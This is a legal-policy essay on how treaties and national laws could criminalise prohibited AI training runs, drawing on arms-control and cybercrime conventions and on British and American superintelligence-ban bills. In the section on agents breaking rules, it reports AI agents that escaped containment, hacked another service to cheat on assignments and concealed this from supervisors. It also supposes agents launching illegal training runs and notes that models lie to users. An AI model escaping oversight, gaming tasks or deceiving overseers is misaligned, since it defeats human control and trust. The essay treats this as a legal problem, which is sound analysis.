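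The convention also provides for regulatory penalties for lesser failings. Article 2A calls for licensing, inspections and "effective sanctions" to enforce licence conditions, as far as is reasonable and practicable. A regulator can thus penalise a power company that fails to maintain its fences, while the criminal courts deal with someone who steals plutonium. An AI treaty could separate deliberate breaches from careless ones in the same way.

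This convention does not apply to military nuclear material or to facilities that contain it. A similar exception in an AI treaty's list of offences would be dangerous, because a company could try to avoid prosecution for a forbidden run by getting a defence contract first.

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking is the classic example of a list of offences that states can partly opt out of. Article 3 requires each party to "establish as criminal offences under its domestic law, when committed intentionally," a long series of acts, from manufacturing drugs to laundering the proceeds. The duty is unconditional for these central offences, but the duty to criminalise possession for personal use is subject to each party's "constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system".

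Lawyers call such wording a constitutional safeguard clause. It lets states join a treaty that they would otherwise have to refuse, but a broad reading can leave the duty it qualifies with little effect. Portugal replaced criminal penalties for possessing drugs for personal use with administrative ones in 2001 and is still a party. In an AI treaty, the obvious place for a safeguard is in the restrictions on publishing research. Extending it to the ban on large training runs would do much more damage.

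The UN Convention against Cybercrime contains the most recent list of offences intended to apply worldwide. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty (version 7 August 2024)* (2024) compares the final draft with the Convention on Cybercrime, which European states and their partners concluded in Budapest in 2001. The article on illegal access to computers is nearly identical in the two texts. Negotiators from countries that agree on very little, including Russia and the United States, could settle on it partly because tested wording already existed.

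They also let governments narrow the offences. A party may limit illegal access to cases where the intruder broke through security measures or had a dishonest or criminal purpose. It may also treat damaging data as a crime only when it causes "serious harm". The Budapest convention allows this second limit only through a reservation, a formal statement that a state makes when it joins, whereas the UN draft allows it without one. Reservations would be safer for an AI treaty because every party could see from the public record which limits the others had adopted.

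The article on hacking tools does not impose liability on anyone who makes or holds such a tool for authorised testing or for protecting a system. AI researchers might want a similar exception. Testing a model for dangerous abilities sometimes requires eliciting them first, and a list of AI offences without an exception could make that work a crime.

Detailed lists can also fail to attract members. In 1998 the Council of Europe concluded a convention requiring its parties to make serious pollution a crime, but it never obtained the three ratifications it needed. The Council adopted a replacement in May 2025, again built around specific offences that every party must create. Several offences in the 1998 text were also weak because they covered only "unlawful" conduct, meaning conduct that broke the party's own environmental rules. A country with lax rules would therefore have had to criminalise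 less. An AI offence defined as "training without a licence" would have the same problem unless the treaty also specified when a licence is required.

### Imposing the duty without a treaty

These clauses bind only the states that join the treaties. In 2004 the UN Security Council imposed a comparable duty on every state. The Council has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions. Chapter VII of the UN Charter empowers the Council to respond to threats to international peace, and all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions.

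The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) classes the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to international peace and security. The Council "decides" that all states shall "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. States must also guard sensitive materials and control exports. The resolution filled a gap for nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 doesn't oblige its parties to pass implementing laws, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes.

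*Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan 2005) traces the origins of the resolution's text. Britain suggested a counter-proliferation committee within the European Union in early 2003. That September, President George W. Bush asked the General Assembly for a resolution calling on all members to "criminalize" proliferation. The five permanent members began exchanging drafts in October and negotiated formally only among themselves until the following March, although other governments and campaign groups saw and commented on the drafts.

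At times the wording changed every few days. Between 16 and 19 December, the drafters invoked Chapter VII for the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls, and added that states must enforce the controls as well as adopt them. By January, Chapter VII covered every operative paragraph. The drafters later dropped a call to "interdict" suspicious shipments, and China agreed only after that change.

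The final text also dropped Bush's verb, "criminalize". It requires laws that "prohibit", and it accepts "criminal or civil penalties" for breaches of export controls. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes the resolution as calling for laws that criminalise these activities. That was certainly the sponsors' aim, and the resolution's references to accomplices and attempts draw on criminal law. But a government that punished weapons trafficking with civil penalties alone could reasonably argue that it had complied with the wording.

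The main objection was that the Council had started to legislate. Governments normally take on a duty to change their criminal law by joining a treaty, after negotiating its text and, in most democracies, seeking parliament's approval. Here fifteen governments wrote a permanent rule for all states, aimed at a general danger rather than a particular crisis. Reaching Critical Will lists 48 states among the speakers at the open debate in April 2004, six days before the vote. Three years later Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's assumed legislative role, and Cuba complained of deliberately ambiguous provisions.

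The Council adopted the resolution unanimously despite the objection. Datan reports that treaty talks on nuclear terrorism had stalled, and that even states worried about Council law-making accepted that it had to act on terrorists' access to these weapons. She suggests that the remaining distrust may have been more about the process than the outcome. Some governments also feared that a rule aimed at private groups would legitimise the weapons some states already had. The Council partly addressed this concern by adding references to disarmament.

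The United States and China could try the same route for AI. If they agreed on a training limit, they could ask the Council to extend it to countries that stayed outside the treaty. They would need nine votes, and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Scher and colleagues mention the Council for a different purpose, as a body to appeal to before resorting to sabotage or seizing chips.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 would sharpen the objection about double standards. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a company that trained a model under a government contract might fall outside the definition. The resolution would then bind start-ups in countries with no frontier industry, while state-backed projects in the United States and China continued. Governments that already resent the Council's power would quickly notice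 this. A resolution could supplement a treaty that also binds those two countries, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

### Three versions of a penalty clause for AI

In MIRI's draft, the duty to impose penalties is in Article IX, among the rules for verifying the research ban, and it does not cover training runs. Article VIII divides restricted research into "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, and "controlled" research, which may go ahead under monitoring. But Article IX requires penalties to deter all "restricted research". Any redraft should correct this because, read literally, it would require states to punish scientists for work that the agreement allows.

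A light version, based on the test ban treaty, could read:

> Each Party shall take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent training runs above the limits in Article IV, and research prohibited under Article VIII, by any person or organisation within its jurisdiction. It shall make anyone who engages in them liable to criminal, civil or administrative penalties.

Almost any government willing to join the agreement could accept this version. The European Union could probably comply with fines of the kind it already has, once its rules also covered models that developers train but never release. Legislatures that dislike new crimes could leave enforcement to a regulator. The drawback is that some parties would choose modest fines, and the others could hardly call that a breach. Extradition between parties would also remain unreliable. This version would therefore rely on every major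 AI country being stricter than the text requires.

A middle version would borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention:

> Each Party shall prohibit any person or organisation within its jurisdiction from conducting training runs or research that this Agreement forbids a Party to conduct, and shall enact penal legislation against intentional breaches of that prohibition.

The clause's main advantage is familiarity, because its formula has bound both the United States and China since 1997. It is also short enough to agree on quickly. Every party would have to create some kind of crime, but the clause names only conducting runs and research, so it doesn't criminalise teaching or publishing.

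The clause treats training and research alike, although the boundary of prohibited research is much less certain than a numerical limit on training. Governments with strong free-speech traditions would either demand a constitutional safeguard for the whole clause, which would weaken the training ban too, or insist on removing research. The clause also would not require states to criminalise hiding chips or lying to inspectors.

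A strong version would list the offences, as the nuclear material and cybercrime conventions do:

> Each Party shall establish the following as criminal offences under its domestic law, when committed intentionally and without authorisation under this Agreement:
>
> (a) conducting or directing a training run above the limits in Article IV;
>
> (b) concealing AI chips or a training run from inspectors, or giving inspectors false information about them;
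>
> (c) continuing a training run or research project after receiving a lawful order to stop it;
>
> (d) attempting, ordering or knowingly assisting any of these acts.
>
> Each Party shall make other breaches of the limits in Articles IV and VIII punishable by criminal or administrative penalties. Nothing in this Article requires a Party to punish a person who promptly reports an inadvertent breach.

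The words "without authorisation" matter because MIRI's draft lets the technical body approve exceptions, for instance for medical technology or safety tests, and some of these may exceed the limit. The plural "limits" covers a second, lower ceiling in Article IV, which requires further training of an existing model to stay below 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one. Paragraph (c) fills a gap in the draft. The technical body can order a pause when a model shows worrying behaviour, but the order binds a company only if national law gives it effect.

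Under this version, prosecutors in every member state could charge roughly the same crime, which makes extradition much easier. It also lets states spare people who promptly report honest mistakes. It obliges states to criminalise research only if the research continues after an order to stop. For other prohibited research, each state could choose between criminal and administrative penalties, so scientists in some countries might still risk prison without having defied an order.

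A fixed list would also take longest to negotiate. Governments would argue over each verb and ask for options like those in the cybercrime convention, such as requiring that the defendant knew of the limit. China and the United States would both want to know whether paragraph (b) covers people who conceal a military data centre on their own government's instructions. Exempting those people would satisfy both governments but badly weaken the agreement. The list can also miss new methods of evasion, though the final catch-all helps.

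The strong version requires parliaments to criminalise much less research than the middle version does, so it may meet less resistance than the strongest option might be expected to. Legislators can also see more easily from its four paragraphs which conduct they must make a crime. If time ran short, negotiators could keep paragraph (a) as the only mandatory crime and cover everything else with the light version. They should be very reluctant to give up paragraph (b), because a developer that can safely lie to inspectors has little reason to fear paragraph (a).

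## Defining the AI offence

Even a detailed treaty clause leaves each parliament to define much of the crime. A prosecutor normally has to prove a forbidden act and a mental element, which is the state of mind the law requires, such as intention or recklessness. Legislators must also decide whether to punish failed attempts and people who help, which excuses to accept, and who has to prove them. Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in Britain and one in the United States, settle most of these points, though neither is likely to pass.

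### The British and American bills

The campaign group ControlAI wrote Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the group published the bill on 7 September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament the next day.

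It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support this one but is considering narrower measures on national security.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some AI company employees endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled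 Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Choosing the act to forbid

An offence can be defined by a result (building superintelligence), a measurable act (training above a limit or holding too many chips) or a breach of procedure (failing to declare something or hiding it). The choice largely determines how hard a case will be to prove.

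| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove about the act | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | The system has the capabilities in the legal definition | Tests of the system, expert witnesses |
| Training above a limit | A single run used more operations than the law allows | Computer logs, chip counts, electricity records |
| Holding unregistered chips | The defendant controlled too many chips outside a monitored site | The chips, purchase records |
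| Failing to declare | The defendant had to declare a run or chips and did not | The official register |
| Concealing | The defendant hid or falsified information | Documents, messages, witnesses |

### Superintelligence as the forbidden result

A ban on the result itself is attractive because nobody can get around it by finding a more efficient way to train, but courts have to be able to apply the definition.

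Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in the full draft of May 2026, defines a superintelligent system as one able to do "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its power to defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition in the bill that Sobel introduced, which Pinsent Masons quotes, is almost identical, with "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm's outline of the introduced bill also matches the main parts of the May draft: a ban on development, controls on precursors, new crimes and a duty to seek a global ban.

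The definition doesn't mention intelligence. A self-spreading hacking program that adapted to each network's defences could arguably meet it, even if the program could do nothing else. Sobel had previously backed an amendment with a different test. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covered AI that could threaten national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". One MP and one campaign group have already produced two definitions, so getting dozens of governments to agree on one will be difficult.

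The American bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced a wider version on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favours an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, objected that this went too far (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

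Raising the standard from matching people to exceeding them helps a little. A jury would still need to know which people to compare the system with, since a system can beat the average adult at chemistry and lose to every chemist. It would also need a list of tasks to decide whether the system exceeds people at "most" of them. The other alternative, whether a system could destroy humanity, is harder for a prosecutor to prove because no laboratory can test it safely. If the prosecution's experts were right about the system, the trial would also come too late to prevent it from being built.

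### Precursors, and whether existing AI is already illegal

Both bills also cover earlier warning signs, probably to address this problem. The May draft of the British bill lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. These count only if an AI system can do them without meaningful human direction. The draft separately lists automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant".

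The American bill lists six "precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems already in use. The first trait listed is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. The sponsors' own press release introducing the bill described today's models as able to do both. Reason also cites an estimate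 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The closest thing to a reply is what Casar told reporters in September, before the article appeared. He said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about the pause, which applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. But the ban on precursor traits is a separate rule, and small models can deceive people too. Scher and colleagues write that current models tend to lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Read literally, the ban on possession would therefore make it a crime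 for a student to knowingly keep such a chatbot, once downloaded, on a laptop.

Reason's reading looks correct, but whether it is an objection depends on what the sponsors want. They may well intend to outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. In that case they should say so in the text, so that nobody has to infer from a press release that something they own has become illegal, and give people time to surrender or delete the systems. Casar has since told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be an important priority in the next Congress. Its drafters would need to define "recursive self-improvement", which appears once in the current bill without a definition.

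### Counting operations and chips

MIRI's draft agreement mostly avoids arguments about capability by setting numerical limits. Alongside its ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and its approval requirement above 10²², it forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The chip limit is easier to understand in terms of computing time. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at its rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 32 chips about one year. Doing so in a hundred days would take about 117 chips, which would cost roughly $3.7 million at the same price per chip.

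The limit on chips therefore helps enforce the limit on training. The largest cluster that the draft allows outside a monitored site would have to run at full capacity for two years to reach the forbidden level, which gives inspectors and informants plenty of time to detect it. Someone with 117 chips has already committed the possession offence before training starts, and police can prove it by counting the chips. But the chip limit does almost nothing to enforce the lower threshold. A legal cluster can pass 10²² in just over a week, and only a duty to seek approval covers that run.

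Proving an illegal run is harder than proving illegal possession. Suppose police find 32 chips that have been running for a year, with the logs deleted. The chips could have performed 10²⁴ operations at peak speed, but real training often achieves less than half of that. At 40 percent, the total would be 4 × 10²³, which is under the limit. A prosecutor would need electricity records, surviving files or a witness to show how heavily the chips were used. Without such evidence, the charge should be possession.

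The defence might also dispute what was counted. Chips can perform about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Some of those formats use whole numbers, so operations in them are not floating-point operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, avoided that loophole by counting "integer or floating-point operations". A national offence should do the same, and should specify whether earlier training of the same model counts towards the total and when several small runs count as one large run.

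The chip rule needs a similar provision about concentration. Ten friends with 16 chips each are individually within the limit, but they should count as one holder if they connect their machines to train one model. The provision must also define control, because two unrelated companies may lawfully rent space in the same building.

An offence defined by a computation threshold can leave out dangerous models or cover harmless ones, since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But people can know in advance whether they are committing it, as the legality principle requires, which is difficult when the offence is defined by words like "superintelligence".

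### Failing to declare, and concealing

The easiest breach to prove may be failure to declare a run. If a law requires developers to declare every run above 10²² FLOP and the register has no entry for one, the prosecutor needs to show only that the run took place and that the defendant was responsible for declaring it.

However, a court may hesitate to imprison someone for failing to perform a duty they did not know existed. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing showed that she knew or probably knew about the requirement. A university laboratory with 20 second-hand chips might be able to use that argument, though a large AI company hardly could. Sending notices to everyone who buys such chips would tell the laboratory about its duty and make any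 later prosecution easier.

ControlAI's draft treats failure to report as a civil matter and deliberate concealment as a crime. Section 12 requires designated suppliers of computing power to keep a register of customers and report on their capacity. A supplier that fails to do so without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty. Section 19 makes it a crime to give false information or to destroy or hide records, but only if the person intended to conceal something relevant to the Act. An executive who orders training logs deleted for that purpose would commit this crime, but an accountant who makes a careless mistake would not. This division is sensible, and an AI treaty could ask for something similar.

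However, a customer who lies to a cloud company about the purpose of a training run does not clearly commit this offence. The offence covers only false information given under section 12 or 13, and section 12 makes the supplier responsible for the customer register. To convict the customer, prosecutors might have to use ordinary fraud law or prove the far more serious offence of developing superintelligence.

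### What the defendant must have known or intended

A treaty clause limited to acts "committed intentionally" does not specify what the person must have intended. An engineer who starts a training run intends to train a model, but she may sincerely believe that the run will stop at 8 × 10²³ operations. If the law requires her to know that it will pass 10²⁴, she is innocent, and a dishonest developer's safest course is to avoid counting operations.

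Adding recklessness removes that incentive. A national offence could read:

> A person commits an offence by conducting or directing, without authorisation, a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations if the person knows that the run will exceed that number, or is aware of a substantial risk that it will and unreasonably takes that risk.

This covers a manager who turns off the counter because he suspects what it will show, but not an engineer who relied on a faulty meter. A regulator could still deal with the engineer.

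"Reckless" has different meanings in different laws. The American Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. English courts have taken a similar view since *R v G* (2003), in which the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys who had not realised that a fire they started would spread. Section 8 of ControlAI's draft is stricter because it also covers someone who "failed to give due consideration" to the risk, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have acted that way. This is close to what other laws call gross negligence. The American bill also punishes reckless violations, so the two countries could treat a thoughtless developer differently even though their laws use the same word. A treaty that covers recklessness should therefore define it.

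### How the British bill makes guilt easier to prove

Under section 7 of ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligent system or to "facilitate" its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. The offence does not require anyone to have built such a system. Facilitation includes automated AI research and activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

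A developer's public statements would be useful evidence of intent. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. An executive could reply that the company wanted an AI that could do brilliant science, not one that could subvert the army, and so never intended to build what section 3 describes. The prosecutor can avoid that dispute by charging facilitation. Someone who deliberately makes an AI better at breaking into computers without human direction commits that offence even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

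Section 8 makes recklessness easier to prove in two ways. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software, and tests later show that the model has also become much better at hacking. Because the company's work produced a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. If the company also failed to filter its training data as the regulations under section 13 required, and this failure had a material connection with the risk, that is enough to establish reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary.

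The court can then convict on proof of a better hacking model and a breach of a data rule, without any evidence that the company came near to superintelligence. The offence carries up to life imprisonment. The presumptions go too far for a crime this serious, though they are understandable because direct evidence of the risk of superintelligence may be impossible to get. The draft also doesn't say whether a defendant may rebut the presumption of substantial risk, and its definition of a "material" improvement formally applies only to section 13.

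In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use presumptions, but only within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. British judges would probably interpret section 8 as allowing a rebuttal, but it would be better to write that into the bill.

Sections 13 and 14 create separate offences. Under section 13, a developer who breaks the rules on precautions without a reasonable excuse is guilty whatever their state of mind. That is defensible because individuals face only a fine, although the May draft's penalty clause cites the wrong subsection. Section 14 forbids intentionally engaging in automated AI research and carries the same penalties as the main ban.

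Section 14 would probably cover work that AI companies already do, an objection Reason also raises against the American bill. But research counts as automated only if the AI sets or materially influences its direction and no person has specified or approved that direction before each material stage. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", whereas its definition of automated research has no such wording. A company might therefore stay within the law by employing someone to approve every stage with little or no review.

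### When AI agents break the rules themselves

More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders' Senate office.

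An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot commit a crime or supply the intention for someone else's. Those messages would be damning if employees had written them, but because an AI agent did, a prosecutor can use them only as evidence about the people who read them or should have been reading them.

If the agents had instead been improving a model and had started an illegal training run, they could have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks with about 840 H100s at peak speed. If the offence required intention and no employee knew about the run, nobody would have been guilty. If it required only recklessness, a manager who realised that the agents might do this and gave them the chips anyway could have been guilty. Before July 2026, many managers could plausibly have said that the possibility never occurred to them, but this will be harder for those who have read about the incident.

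Section 14 of ControlAI's draft handles this case fairly well because it criminalises an earlier human decision. People commit the offence when they deliberately set agents to work on AI research without approving each stage, whatever the agents do next. The drawback is that the section also punishes people whose agents behave perfectly.

Less drastically, a treaty could require developers to supervise their agents, with regulatory penalties for poor supervision, and to stop and report any illegal run as soon as they discover it. An executive who learned of the run and let it continue would then be acting knowingly. ControlAI's draft supports this approach by treating each further day of a banned activity as a new offence. However, a company could benefit from discovering illegal runs slowly, so the duty to supervise would need to include keeping logs and checking them.

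### Attempts and assistance

Ideally, inspectors will stop an illegal run before it passes the limit. But if the law punishes only completed runs, a developer stopped this way would escape prosecution.

If police reach the group with 32 chips six months into its planned one-year run, the count will stand at about 5 × 10²³ and no illegal run will have taken place. Prosecutors can still charge an attempt based on the planned length of the run, which is probably in a configuration file. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and six months of training clearly meets that test. Buying the chips might not, but in this case it is a possession offence anyway.

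Criminalising attempts is less suitable for the offence in section 7 of the British draft, because that offence already covers activities designed to facilitate development, and an attempt to facilitate could be several steps away from any dangerous system. Courts would have to decide whether somebody who applied for a grant to study automated research had tried to help create superintelligence. The United States has no general federal law against attempts, so Congress has to criminalise them offence by offence. The sponsors' summary of 3 September extended the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans.

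Criminalising assistance could punish people who did not know they were helping an illegal run, because AI development relies on many people who may know very little about it. Cloud companies rent out the chips, investors provide money and electricians wire the building. A rule against "knowingly assisting" an illegal run covers a supplier who was told the plan but not one who simply delivered the equipment. It can also miss suppliers who take care not to ask. ControlAI's draft addresses this by requiring suppliers of computing power to report suspected offences.

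For everyone else, the draft is severe. Under section 22, an individual who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence also commits that offence. The prosecutor does not have to prove knowledge. The participant must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known, *and* that they took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. An electrician who wired the data centre without wondering what it was for could meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Changing "and" to "or" would make the defence too easy, because someone who deliberately asked no questions could rely on a lack of intention. It would be simpler to make the prosecutor prove knowledge or recklessness.

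### Defences and who has to prove them

A licence is the most obvious defence, and it is reasonable to make the defendant produce it. English courts have long required this of people accused of doing something the law allows only with permission, such as selling alcohol, and the Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in *R v Edwards* (1975). Defendants know whether they have a licence and can easily prove it, whereas proving an innocent state of mind is much harder.

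Section 22 uses the word "show", which could place either an evidential or a legal burden on the defendant. Under an evidential burden, the defendant only has to point to enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Under a legal burden, the defendant must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities, so a jury that is undecided about the defence must convict.

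The House of Lords considered both kinds of burden in *Sheldrake v. DPP* (2004) and a linked terrorism case. It allowed a legal burden on a man found drunk in charge of a car, who had to prove that there was no likelihood of his driving it. For a person accused of belonging to a banned organisation, it reduced the burden to an evidential one, partly because the statute could otherwise punish people who had done nothing blameworthy. A court would probably do the same for an AI offence with a possible life sentence. Drafters should specify an "evidential burden" in the statute to avoid an appeal on the point.

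Safety research needs its own defence. Under section 7 of ControlAI's draft, training a model to hack better in order to test it looks like an activity designed to improve a precursor skill. The section rules out good intentions and connection with other research as defences to the intentional offence. The ban also binds the Crown, so even the government's AI Security Institute has no obvious exemption. The draft is right to refuse a general defence of good intentions, because almost every developer would claim it. A licence for named testing projects would protect useful research without giving every developer a defence.

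People who report their own mistakes also need protection from the day the offences take effect. ControlAI's draft bill requires ministers to create a self-reporting scheme for accidents, open to those who took prescribed precautions, within six months of the bill becoming law. But the offences take effect after three months, so for up to three months an engineer who discovered an accident could be criminally liable and have no scheme to report it under.

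The protection for whistleblowers has a similar flaw. It gives immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the ban on developing superintelligence is in Part 2. These look like mistakes that a parliamentary committee would correct, but until it did, a cautious lawyer would have to advise the engineer not to speak up.

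## Keeping the offence current when technical limits change

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective over time, because developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount. Suppose their methods become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. MIRI's draft would slow this progress by restricting research, but Scher and colleagues expect the models that people can train at the limit to improve, perhaps a lot, before any agreement takes effect. It therefore has to be possible to lower the limit, and the criminal law has to change to match.

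If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft lets the Director-General, who heads its technical body, immediately change the training limits, the number of chips that people may keep outside monitored sites, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any Council member can veto it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

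Few parliaments could pass a criminal statute in thirty days. If national law is to keep up, parliament has to decide in advance how far it will let an outside body change what a crime covers.

### One training run under two kinds of law

The legality principle rules out vague and retroactive crimes. A changing limit can satisfy it if people can find out the current number before they exceed it and that number already has legal force in their country.

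A statute can state the treaty's limit in two ways. It can copy the number and forbid runs of "more than 10²⁴ operations". Everyone can then read the whole offence in one place, but only a new vote in parliament can change the limit. Or it can use a dynamic reference, which adopts an outside limit as it changes, for instance by forbidding runs of "more operations than Article IV of the Agreement allows at the time". The offence then stays up to date, but readers have to look up the number elsewhere, and parliament no longer controls it.

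The difference matters most when a limit drops during a lawful run. Suppose a company starts an approved run that performs 10²² operations a day.

| Date | Operations so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The run starts, with 8 × 10²³ operations planned |
| 10 April | 4 × 10²³ | The Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ |
| 20 April | 5 × 10²³ | The run reaches the new limit |
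| 10 May | 7 × 10²³ | The change lapses unless the Executive Council has approved it |
| 20 May | 8 × 10²³ | The run ends |

If the statute copied the old limit, the company can finish the run without committing a crime. Even if parliament adopted the new limit in June, a court could not apply it to a run that ended in May. But Article IV obliges the company's government not to permit runs above the current limit, and to halt any it discovers until the technical body lets them resume. If its regulator has no power to stop the run, the government will breach the agreement even though the company has obeyed the law.

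Under a dynamic reference, the people running the project start committing a crime on 20 April, when the run passes the new limit. This isn't retroactive, because the limit fell ten days earlier. But if the limit had fallen on 30 April, the run would already have reached 6 × 10²³ operations. An offence of conducting "a run of more than 5 × 10²³ operations" would then cover even a company that stopped at once, punishing it for operations that were lawful when it performed them. The statute should therefore punish only people who continue the run after the change.

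Under the thirty-day rule, if Washington or Beijing vetoes the change, the old limit returns by 10 May and the rest of the run is lawful. Anyone charged over the weeks before that would cite Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which entitles offenders to a lighter penalty introduced after their offence, and would argue that having no penalty counts as a lighter one. Under Germany's criminal code, laws meant to apply for a limited time still cover acts committed while they were in force. An AI statute should include a similar rule, because otherwise some developers will carry on and bet on a veto.

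A transition rule would fix most of the remaining unfairness:

> If the limit falls during an authorised training run, a person who continues the run commits no offence until seven days after the regulator gives the developer written notice of the new limit. If the regulator orders the developer to stop sooner, this protection ends when the developer receives the order.

In the example, notice on 10 April would take effect on 17 April, when the count stood at 4.7 × 10²³. The company could save its work and stop in time, or ask the technical body for permission to finish. The rule protects only runs already under way, because a grace period for new ones would give developers a reason to start as many as possible before it ended.

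### How other treaties update their lists

Several older treaties depend on lists that change more often than the treaties themselves.

| List | Who changes it | When a change takes effect | Can a state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | The member states | Normally 180 days after notice | No |
| Drugs under the 1971 UN psychotropics convention | The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, by a two-thirds vote | 180 days after notice | Partly |
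| UN Security Council sanctions lists | A committee of Council members, by consensus | Immediately | No |
| CITES Appendices I and II | The member states, by a two-thirds vote | 90 days after the meeting | Yes, species by species |
| Limits in MIRI's draft | The Director-General, then the Executive Council | Immediately, for 30 days at first | No, but Council members have a veto |

The chemical schedules offer the best evidence of how long national laws take to catch up. In March 2018, an attacker in Britain used a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. According to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, the attack started the political process that led member states to add novichoks to the schedules in November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that they went into Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with mainly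 military uses. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

National law took much longer to change. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 82 of 193 member states had added the change to their national law by July 2025, five years after it took effect. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Of those 99, 27 had reported no implementing law at all, and 72 had at least some legislation but had reported no update. The Western group had the highest share, with 21 of 29 states, while Africa had 13 of 52. States report on themselves, so some may have updated their laws without saying so.

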